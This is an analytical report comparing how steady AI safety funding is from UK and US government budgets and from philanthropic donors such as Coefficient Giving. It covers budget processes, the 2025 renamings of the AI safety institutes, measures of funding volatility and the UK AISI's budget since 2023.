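# How steady is AI safety funding? Government budgets and philanthropic commitments compared

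## How governments and donors commit money, and how to measure steadiness

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Much of this work is technical, such as studying how a model arrives at its answers, looking for training methods that make it follow instructions reliably, and testing whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Other work concerns rules and institutions, such as the standards a model should meet before its release. Most of the cost is salaries and computing time.

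Governments fund AI safety through national institutes and research grants to universities. The two most relevant institutes here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Private money comes from foundations and individual donors. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. AI companies also employ safety researchers, but this comparison excludes that spending because it follows corporate strategy and mostly stays inside the firm.

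All these payers make commitments, meaning promises to provide money at a future date. A line in a budget plan, a pledge in an interview and a signed grant agreement may all be for the same sum, but some are much harder to withdraw than others.

### The American public dollar

A US agency begins work on its budget about 18 months before the fiscal year, which runs from October to September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, the agency sends its request in late summer or early autumn to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB returns it with changes, which the agency can appeal. The president then sends Congress a single request for the whole government, due on the first Monday in February. For NIST, the Department of Commerce reviews the figures before they go to OMB. The department, OMB or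 the president can remove a programme from the request, but the request is published about eight months before the fiscal year starts and does not itself provide any money.

Congress can also change the president's request a lot. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists NIST's fiscal 2026 funding as $1,183.9 million, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress. On the same basis, the president requested $854.0 million for 2027, and the House version came to $1,025.2 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from a $175 million manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end and the House kept. For the laboratories, whose account includes the AI work, the House figure was slightly below the president's. The president's request would also more than double CAISI's own budget line while shrinking NIST's total, so an agency's total is a poor guide to any one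 programme inside it.

The House and Senate each draft their bills in twelve subcommittees, usually from the spring onwards. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes several ways funding can be blocked or delayed. A committee can leave a programme out, the two chambers must agree on identical text, ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and the president can veto the result. Most of this happens in public, so recipients get some months of warning. Small programmes are less secure because bills mostly grant lump sums to large accounts. The detailed instructions are often in a committee's written report, which does not bind the agency unless Congress writes it into the law, though agencies tend to follow such reports anyway.

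Congress is nearly always late in passing appropriations, the laws that let agencies spend stated sums, normally for one fiscal year. Saturno and Lynch count only four years since fiscal 1977 in which it enacted every regular appropriations bill on time, most recently fiscal 1997. Until an appropriation passes, Congress keeps agencies running with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds funding at last year's level. The final bills tend to pass between December and May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2023). Most stopgaps forbid agencies to start new programmes, so an established team keeps its money while a team that expected to grow may wait half the year or longer. If Congress passes neither kind of law, the agency must stop most of its operations. Staff know when a stopgap expires but may not know until the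 last days whether Congress will replace it.

Once Congress has appropriated money, the executive may not, with limited exceptions, spend more or less than that amount or use it for something else. OMB still controls the release of funds over the year, and the agency's spending plan must still pass review. Gates and Szakal list executive review of NIST's fiscal 2026 plan as a separate step. A programme that depends on a lump sum can lose funding at this point without a vote in Congress, and no public timetable shows when that could happen.

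Recent events have also made appropriations themselves less secure. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president propose to cancel appropriated money and withhold it in the meantime. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, the money can be withheld for up to 45 days of continuous session, after which the agency must get it unless Congress has approved the cancellation. But if the proposal arrives with fewer than 45 such days left in the fiscal year and Congress does nothing, the money stays frozen until it expires, as the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains. President Trump used this manoeuvre, called a "pocket rescission", to cancel $810 million on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until November. GAO considers the practice illegal. A year earlier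 he had blocked $4.9 billion of foreign aid in the same way, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him, giving weight to his authority over foreign affairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026).

NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reports that $567 million of the total was for services for refugees and other non-citizens, with smaller cuts to research and nonprofit grants on climate change and on racial and gender minorities. Neither news account lists an AI programme. The cancellations are relevant to AI safety only because this was domestic funding that Congress had approved and the president had signed into law, and the recipients had less than a week's notice.

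### The British public pound

In Britain, the Treasury allocates money to departments for several years at a time in a spending review, before Parliament approves the spending year by year. The 2025 review set investment budgets up to 2029-30. Parliament does not vote on the review itself. According to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*, MPs approve spending only for the current year, so the later years of a review are government plans and give no legal right to spend. The chancellor can revise them at a budget or at the next review. A recipient may therefore have years of notice about its funding, but only a few months if the plan changes.

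Budgets become less certain as money passes from the government to researchers. The government announced £86 billion for research and development over the four years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent, received £58.5 billion of that and allocated £38.6 billion to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. UKRI has published yearly figures for its share, including about £1.6 billion for all kinds of AI, but asks readers to treat its budgets "as a guide" because it plans to move money as opportunities arise. A university team can therefore look up a four-year total without knowing whether next year's grant competition will take place.

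Ministers and officials decide how to divide a department's budget. Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), a department that wants to spend more on one policy must normally spend less on another. The most likely threat to a small body's funding is therefore its own parent department. The body is partly protected because departments may not move money from capital budgets to day-to-day ones. DSIT counts research and development as capital, so it cannot use research funds to cover its running costs, though it can move them to other research. The Treasury can also ring-fence a sum, which the department then cannot move without the Treasury's consent.

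Parliament then authorises the spending through the yearly estimates. Before the financial year starts in April, it grants an advance, usually 45% of the previous year's total, and it normally passes the full amounts by mid-July. MPs outside government can propose cuts, but not increases, to the few estimates they debate, and most estimates pass without a recorded vote. Parliament hardly ever blocks the money, so a British institute has little reason to fear an American-style shutdown. But no independent committee can restore its budget against the government's wishes.

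Changes within the year come last, and Parliament approves them in a Supplementary Estimate. DSIT's February memorandum on its Supplementary Estimate (DSIT, 2026) shows research spending at the Office for Life Sciences falling 83%, from £129.0 million at the start of the year to £22.3 million. Most of the money had moved elsewhere in government, with £43.1 million going to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments and the rest to UKRI, so that line read alone could be mistaken for a collapse in funding. The same table could make AISI's research funding look newer than it is, because it shows none before 2025-26, although the institute dates from 2023. Outsiders could learn of the transfers only when DSIT published the memorandum, seven weeks before the year closed.

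A department loses most of the money it doesn't spend within the year. The Treasury lets the largest departments, including DSIT, carry forward up to 0.75% of their day-to-day budgets and 1.5% of their capital budgets, with more flexibility for big investment projects, but only if they forecast the underspend in time. They cannot build up a reserve from one year to the next.

### The donor's dollar

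A donor's money often starts as shares in a company the donor founded, so its value can drop overnight if the share price falls. The donor may have publicly promised most of it to charity, but a statement of intent is not legally binding. Courts will sometimes enforce a written pledge to a named charity, particularly if the charity has already spent money in reliance on it. Until the donor transfers any of the money, they can withhold all of it, and the people who would have received it will probably not find out.

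Once donors transfer assets to a foundation, they cannot take them back for private use. US tax law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. This sets a minimum for its total giving but not for any single cause, and the minimum falls when the investments lose value. The donor often chairs the board or appoints its members, and so can still influence what the foundation funds. Many donors instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. Federal law sets no minimum yearly payout for these funds.

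The foundation's yearly budget divides the money between causes. No legislature votes on it, and no law obliges the foundation to publish it in advance. A board can decide in one meeting to leave a field, and a grantee may find out only when it asks for a renewal. Once the budget is set, programme staff investigate applicants and recommend sums, which senior staff or the board approve. With Coefficient Giving, these roles are partly split between organisations, since its staff recommend grants and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. An applicant can't safely hire against a grant until both sides have signed.

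A signed grant is the most secure stage of a philanthropic commitment. It commonly runs for one to three years, and the foundation pays it in instalments after each progress report. The foundation can withhold an instalment if the grantee breaks the terms or abandons the project, but otherwise the grantee knows from the start when the last payment will come. Renewal is uncertain, and the funder decides how much notice to give. Some foundations give a final exit grant to cover a year or so of winding down, though they are not obliged to. The remaining risk to money already received is a clawback, a legal demand to return it after the donor goes bankrupt. Grantees funded by the owners of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange faced this risk after the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

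A three-year grant agreement can commit a foundation for longer than a one-year appropriation commits Congress. But very few people have to agree before a foundation ends its support, while members of the House and Senate can still defend an American programme that the president wants to close.

### Five tests of steadiness

"Steady" can mean that the money continues, that it goes on paying for the same work, or that the same people go on doing it. One budget can pass on the first count and fail on the other two. The comparison therefore needs several measures:

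- Largest fall: the biggest percentage drop from a peak to a later low in a series of yearly funding. If a programme had 30 at its peak and later 12, the fall is (30 − 12) / 30, or 60%.
- Notice given: the time between the day the recipient learns of a cut and the day the money stops.
- Time to recover: the number of years from the peak until funding reaches that level again. Where it has not, the honest entry is "not yet".
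- Continuity of purpose: whether the money still pays for the work it was first meant for. Mission statements and published research are the evidence, and a new name by itself settles little.
- Continuity of staff: the share of people in post before a change who are still there afterwards, with special attention to the leadership.

The largest fall can only stay the same or grow as a record gets longer, so a three-year-old institute will tend to look steadier than a foundation with ten years of accounts, even if both run the same risk. Yearly totals also hide a freeze that begins and ends within one year. The Office for Life Sciences shows why one has to check whether missing money was cut or moved elsewhere. If another body takes over both the money and the work, the funding has continued, and the tests of purpose and staff will show any damage.

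The list leaves out variance, the most familiar measure of unsteadiness. Variance is the average squared distance of each year's figure from the mean, so it counts good and bad surprises equally and ignores their order. Three invented series, in millions, show this problem.

| Funding in four successive years | Variance | Largest fall | Last year compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0% | the same |
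| 10, 30, 12, 40 | 157 | 60% | four times as much |
| 40, 12, 30, 10 | 157 | 75% | a quarter |

Measured by variance, the flat series is perfectly steady and the other two are equally unsteady. Yet 10, 30, 12, 40 never drops below the flat series and pays out 92 in total rather than 40, so almost any director would accept it. The last row has the same four sums in reverse order and shows a programme in decline.

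The 60% fall in the middle row still does harm, even though 12 million is more than the programme had at the start. Suppose each post costs 0.2 million a year and the money pays only for salaries. The programme employs 150 people in the second year but can afford only 60 in the third, so 90 people lose their jobs, including some who recently moved house to take them. To employ 150 people again, the programme would need its budget to rise by 150%.

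A budget cut does more harm than an equal increase does good, because experience takes time to build and is lost as soon as people leave. Suppose, for simplicity, that a new recruit to a team of 100 does half the work of an experienced colleague in the first year and all of it afterwards. If the budget falls by 30% for one year and then returns, the team loses 30 person-years of work during the cut and another 15 while the replacements learn. If the budget instead rises by 30% for one year and then returns, the 30 recruits contribute 15 person-years before they leave. The cut loses three times as much work as the increase adds, not counting severance pay, months of recruiting, or the good people who resign as soon as they hear rumours. The difference is smaller for computing time, because a programme can usually buy less one year and more the next.

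Savings can prevent much of the damage from a drop in funding. A charity that receives 10, 30, 12 and 40 in successive years could save 9 in the second year and spend 10, 21, 21 and 40, so that its spending never falls, provided its funders let it keep reserves. Public bodies can seldom do this, because British departments can carry little forward and most American appropriations expire after a year, though Congress sometimes grants money for longer. The same drop in funding can therefore force a government institute to cut more of its staff than a well-run charity would.

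## Four views on which money is steadier

The people who argue about how steady AI safety funding is mostly want to make one source of it more durable. Legislators and advocacy groups want a firmer legal footing for public institutes, and the head of a large grantmaker defends patient private giving. Hardly any of them compare the two sources, but their arguments lead to different answers about which is more reliable.

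### Public money with a law behind it

An American cabinet secretary can rename or reorganise an office that exists only by executive decision, but abolishing one that Congress has written into law normally takes another act of Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that gives CAISI this protection. MeriTalk reported that he told a hearing in January 2026 it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", and that the government needed something with a "long-term mission". Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should pass such a law.

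Outside groups had been asking for a legal basis for CAISI since the Biden administration. In October 2024 ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, led a joint letter urging Congress to authorise CAISI's predecessor before the end of the year, which they said would give "much needed certainty". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, a news site whose main funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that a legal basis would help insulate the centre from political influence and that the added stability might attract more talent.

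The best historical evidence for this view is the age of CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Congress in an April letter that NIST has contributed to technical standards for over a century. Very few donors stay interested in a cause for that long, and a centre with a permanent place inside such an agency could plausibly outlast the ministers who favour it and the fortunes of private supporters.

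But a law would not guarantee the funding. The signatories of the same letter asked Congress to maintain NIST's AI funding and then raise it. Two years earlier, more than 90 organisations had made a similar request, according to Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*. Supporters have to keep asking because an authorising law only sets out a body's duties and the sums Congress may give it, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year up to fiscal 2032, a level he called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only half that amount.

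CAISI has also received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years without a law codifying it, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. Codification would therefore protect the centre's existence more than its budget. It has also been slow. Committees in both chambers had approved bills by the time of the 2024 letter, but Obernolte had to introduce a new one in 2026, and it had still not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

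Britain has had a similar idea. After the 2024 election Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was preparing an AI bill that would turn AISI into an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. More distance from ministers might have protected the institute's judgement, but it would not by itself have stopped ministers and the Treasury from changing its income.

Obernolte and Americans for Responsible Innovation want to keep a particular public body going, and they could be right about how to do that even if donors were more reliable funders than government. Neither claims that public money is steadier than philanthropy.

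### Donors who face no election

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, gives the fullest defence of long-term private funding in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He recalls that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. The field had few trained people and no agreed strategy. The grants went mainly to training programmes and young research centres, which had a lot of freedom to try different approaches. Berger says this funding "felt highly speculative at the time".

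Berger's main example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Coefficient Giving first funded the programme in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first full cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He argues that early grants compound, because the people they train go on to staff and found other organisations.

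It is hard to imagine a government making that grant in 2019. A minister would have had to defend spending public money on a student project about a danger most voters had never heard of, and then defend it again at the next budget. A foundation's staff had to convince only their colleagues and one wealthy couple. Britain and the United States set up their institutes in 2023, eight years after Coefficient Giving started. A comparison that begins in 2023 therefore leaves out the years when only philanthropists were willing to build up the field through dedicated institutions.

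Berger tells similar stories about campaigners for more housing and about farm animal welfare, where the same person has led the grantmaking since 2015. These stories suggest that Coefficient Giving has a habit of backing unfashionable causes for a decade, and didn't just get lucky with AI. But he picked them because they succeeded, and he doesn't say how many early grantees lost their funding after a year or two. MATS therefore shows what a patient donor can achieve, but not how many grantees can count on such patience.

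Parts of the letter also count against the idea that a donor's freedom makes funding steadier. Berger wants to avoid becoming "too bureaucratic to pivot when new opportunities arise", but a pivot towards one group of grantees can easily take money from another. He also says that Coefficient Giving has historically divided its money so that an extra dollar does roughly the same amount of good in any of its funds. If one area offers more, money should move there until the returns are level. This is a sensible way to do good with a limited sum, but a research group can lose support simply because something else has come to look better. Berger now puts less weight on these trade-offs, partly because nearly every fund has a larger budget this year. They would presumably matter more again if the total stopped growing.

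He does not compare his organisation's steadiness with that of governments either. He comes closest when he lists governments' retreat from development aid as one reason he sees more good opportunities for giving.

### Two payers and some savings

It is fairly easy to argue from the evidence that an organisation should take money from both governments and donors and also keep a reserve, although neither Obernolte nor Berger makes this argument. The first reason is that just a few people can disrupt either source.

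Congress can protect a budget for years while a few officials decide who runs the work and whether the results are published. In 2026, according to Transformer, a small group of White House and cabinet officials, along with several business leaders, fought over how to handle Anthropic's newest models, while CAISI tested them but had little influence on the outcome. The White House had already removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. None of these events affected CAISI's appropriation.

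On the private side, Coefficient Giving still relies mainly on Good Ventures, and Berger says its leadership team was almost entirely new in 2025. Giving rose that year, so the turnover did not visibly reduce the total. But a grantee whose programme had one strong supporter among the departing managers could still have worried about its funding, and had no elected representative to appeal to.

Adding a second payer can make an organisation less likely to lose all its income but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose, for illustration, that any payer has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. An organisation with a single payer has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it gets half its income from each of two payers, and the two stop for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing exactly half rises to 18%. The average loss is 10% of the budget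 in both cases.

Savings make that swap worthwhile. If all the income stops, a reserve equal to six months of spending lasts six months, which is barely enough time to find a new funder and less than most funders need to decide. If only half the income stops, the same reserve keeps everyone employed for a year. This calculation assumes that the payers stop for unrelated reasons. If they always stop together, the chance of losing everything goes back up to 10%, and the second payer adds paperwork without reducing that risk.

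Charities and university groups can follow this advice more easily than public institutes, which can rarely save money. The field as a whole can still draw on both kinds of money. Berger says that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some government institutes, so private grants have already paid for training that benefits public employers. If one of those institutes closed, privately funded groups could hire some of its staff, provided they had money to spare.

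Adding donors is a weaker form of insurance. Coefficient Giving raised over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, mainly to grow. But Berger expects much of the new philanthropy to come from the AI boom, and donors who got rich from the same industry could all become poorer at the same time.

### Steady money for a different purpose

Critics of the two renamings of 2025 were worried about the work the institutes would do, and most of them said nothing about money.

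When Kyle turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope, and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with those harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted the change with a promise by Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain moved its policy away from AI safety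 altogether to align with Washington.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains why replacing the word "safety" with "security" could matter. Safety means preventing harm in general, as with aircraft or power stations, while security usually implies an attacker. An institute that took "security" literally might study how criminals use a model and neglect failures that involve no criminal.

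Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, worried instead about the standard of the research. The institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), which quotes her, partly welcomes the change because AI systems in defence carry serious risks that somebody ought to examine. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems for use before they were ready, and she wanted the evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. On her account, the standard could fall while the subject of the research stayed the same, so a list of research topics would not reveal the change.

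The government replied that it had changed very little. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's assurance that the AI institute's work "won't change", and quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the government could not ignore possible risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

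That letter answers much of the Center for AI Policy's concern, at least on paper. The reply about bias is less convincing. Kyle said both that the institute's work would stay the same and that it would not focus on bias, and both can be true only if its staff had never done much on bias. Bhatti's criticism of the government supports his account. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she wanted the institute to promote the use of AI and complained that the government was "doubling down" on an existing focus on narrow risks. Sunak's speech shows only that the official remit was once wider. Finding out what the staff actually worked on would require comparing their research before and after February 2025.

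The US government itself announced a change of direction. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains of "censorship and regulations" and promises that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It keeps the testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also assigns CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to trade policy than to safety research.

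In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) see a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. They note that OpenAI had asked for the body to become a single "front door" to the government, and that Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact. They analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans and found that nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on public interest, responsible AI and safety. The comments are good evidence of what those groups wanted, but they can't show that CAISI's researchers changed their work. The essay also appeared only a month after the renaming.

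MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, read the same announcement as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Obernolte also thinks the centre has kept many of the same functions. Both men want Congress to support CAISI, which gives them a reason to stress continuity, though the tests listed in Lutnick's statement partly confirm their view.

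Researchers should also want some change in a subject that moves this fast. A programme that had kept to its 2023 plans would be steady but not very useful. It matters more whether anybody still works on the harms that an institute drops, so Kyle's claim about the rest of his department needs checking. A law would not settle the matter either, since it would protect whatever mission Congress wrote into it. Obernolte's bill would rename the centre again, this time with "Security" in the title, and a later government that preferred a broader remit might need a new act.

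### The facts in dispute

These views rest on different expectations about what usually happens to money and the people who control it. The answers to four factual questions would help most in deciding which expectations are right.

1. Do political changes cut safety budgets or redirect them? If they cut them, CAISI needs reliable support in Congress most of all, whereas if governments go on paying for altered work, the critics of the renamings have found the bigger problem. In Britain a narrower remit has so far come with more money, because the autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The next American test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers of Congress after the elections described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

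2. How deep are donor shocks, and how often do they come? Berger's decade of patient support is one good run by one funder. A grantee can save up for a 20% cut every few years, but hardly any can save enough to survive the sudden loss of a main donor.

3. Do other countries and other fields show the same pattern? The public institutes for AI safety are too young to have seen many changes of government. Supporters of public money can point to NIST's century and Berger can point to farm animal welfare, but each has chosen a favourable case.

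4. Do governments and donors fail at the same time? If private giving tends to rise when public budgets fall, even a modest second payer is valuable insurance. If a slump in the AI industry would shrink the donors' fortunes and the politicians' interest together, an organisation with both kinds of money is less safe than its accounts suggest, and would need a larger reserve.

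## British public funding since 2023

Britain set up the first state institute for AI safety, so it has the longest funding record, but that record covers only three and a half years. In that time the governing party has changed, and the institute has changed its name, faced a planned cut, and then won an increase equal to two years of its budget.

### The promise of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The taskforce was to study the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own capabilities. When Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, only the safety research moved, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The other two functions stayed with DSIT's policy staff. The paper cites the £100 million as proof that Britain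 was spending more on AI safety than any other country, but the taskforce presumably did not plan to spend all of it on safety.

The Bletchley Park summit, where Sunak launched the institute, makes the early totals even harder to interpret. The two-day conference cost the department £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. If that is counted as safety spending, the total peaks in 2023-24 and falls the next year only because the summit was over.

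The institute's long-term funding was based on one sentence in the 2023 paper, in which DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". Most people probably never saw that condition. A UK government press release from the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, reported Sunak's commitment to invest for the rest of the decade but left the condition out. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee only that the taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure".

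The condition required the institute to keep showing that it needed the money. DSIT also didn't state the amount. If the taskforce had spread its £100 million evenly over two financial years, the promise would have been worth £50 million a year, and the £60 million that DSIT later planned for AISI would exceed it, but if most of the £100 million fell in 2024-25, £60 million would fall short. The spending review then in force ended in March 2025, so Sunak was promising about five years of money that the Treasury had not yet allocated, with a general election due within 15 months.

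### What Labour kept and what it cancelled

Labour won that election in July 2024. Keir Starmer became prime minister, Rachel Reeves chancellor and Peter Kyle technology secretary. In early August the new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and a £500 million expansion of the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers. The Edinburgh machine would have been Britain's first "exascale" computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Ministers said Sunak's government had announced both projects without setting aside the money.

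Reeves restored much of this in the spending review of June 2025. Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review* lists up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource as part of a plan for AI worth more than £2 billion. Edinburgh waited ten months for the new pledge, and its maximum was about 6% below the old sum. Researchers who had planned their work around the machine lost at least those ten months, because it still had to be bought and built after the pledge.

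The cancellation also affected AISI, though the effect would not appear in the institute's budget. In 2023 DSIT had promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, so a smaller expansion meant less computing time for it in later years. Labour dropped projects that the Conservatives had announced but not started building, and completed the machines already under construction. The largest of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol, launched in July 2025, according to DSIT.

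The institute itself did much better. In May 2024, six weeks before the election, Donelan had announced £8.5 million of grants for outside researchers. The AI Security Institute opened the scheme under a new minister on 15 October, offering up to £200,000 per applicant. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, with the rest to follow.

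The day before the grants opened, the junior technology minister told Parliament that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing (Clark, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A Treasury minister repeated this early in 2025 and promised to support and grow the institute. But that June, after a year under Labour, the institute still had none of the promised legal protection, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) described it as a DSIT directorate.

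Cost probably explains some of the difference between the institute and the computers. The two computer projects came to £1.3 billion, about twenty times AISI's annual funding, so cutting the institute would have saved little by comparison. AISI was also already staffed. *Fourth progress report*, which the institute published in May 2024, lists more than 30 technical researchers and announces an office in San Francisco, whereas the Edinburgh machine did not exist yet. Labour also wanted the work done. Its manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and a government needs people who can test such models in order to regulate them. A single change of government can't show which of these reasons mattered most. If it was Labour's own interest in the subject, AISI's funding has not yet been tested under a government that would rather not have the institute.

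### What the new name changed

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

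Critics of the renaming feared that it would make the institute's remit much narrower. In the 2023 paper, DSIT had set four priorities for testing models, and three of them plainly survive: whether a model could help someone do harm, how well its safeguards hold up, and whether people could lose control of it. Kyle's examples don't include loss of control, but his letter did mention risks from the models themselves.

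The fourth priority was the effect of AI on society. In 2023 this covered biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm, invasions of privacy, manipulation, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. The government removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus in 2025, and presumably also dropped the 2023 idea of building tools to check training data for bias. It is less clear whether the other topics remain. For example, a director could probably justify studying how chatbots manipulate people under the new remit, but could also cite the remit as a reason to stop. Fraud and child sexual abuse are the clearest additions, since neither appears in the 2023 priorities.

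The institute may have lost less in practice than the documents suggest. Its first technical results, published nine months before the renaming, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. This gives some support to Kyle's claim that the work would not change, though one round of tests can't show what all the staff were doing.

The word "security" also describes the institute's work poorly. In the 2023 paper, DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon is safety work, so the old name suits most of Kyle's examples better. Donelan had said from the start that the institute's scope included both safety and security.

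### Four years at £60 million

In the June 2025 spending review, Reeves gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World and Pinsent Masons both reported the total without a yearly figure. DSIT (2025) gave the yearly figures on 30 October, when it published its research plans up to 2029-30. AISI had £66 million in 2025-26. Its budget would fall by 9% to £60 million in 2026-27 and stay at that level through 2029-30.

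With the budget frozen in cash terms, inflation further reduces what it buys each year. The table shows the planned budget in 2025-26 prices under two assumed inflation rates, the lower of which is the Bank of England's target.

| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025-26 prices, 2% inflation | In 2025-26 prices, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026-27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
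| 2027-28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028-29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029-30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

The last figure in the 2% column is 60 / 1.02⁴, which adjusts for four years of inflation. At that rate, the institute's budget would be 16% lower in real terms by 2029-30, and at 3% it would be 19% lower. To keep up with 2% inflation, DSIT would have had to budget about £277 million over the four years instead of £240 million. Even that might not have been enough, because the institute hires AI researchers, whose pay can rise much faster than prices in general.

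DSIT says in a footnote that the money reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations", but does not explain the 9% drop. It is hard to see how the institute could do the same work with less, unless the £66 million included one-off purchases such as equipment.

DSIT put its capital budget, which includes research, £722.9 million higher in 2026-27 than the year before, so a shortage of money in the department does not explain AISI's lower budget. Of the nine lines in the October table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes end the period lower in cash than they began, and the EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down. UKRI's budget grows by 13%. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million, and DSIT says it will look for chances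 to give the agency still more. It says nothing similar about AISI. In October 2025 ministers seem to have wanted to keep the institute but not to put new money into it.

In September 2026 Mint's *AI oversight* called AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, citing the £240 million and an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures cover different periods, since the £240 million averages £60 million a year over four years and the £66 million was the budget for the year before. The column's claim that CAISI gets far less is better supported.

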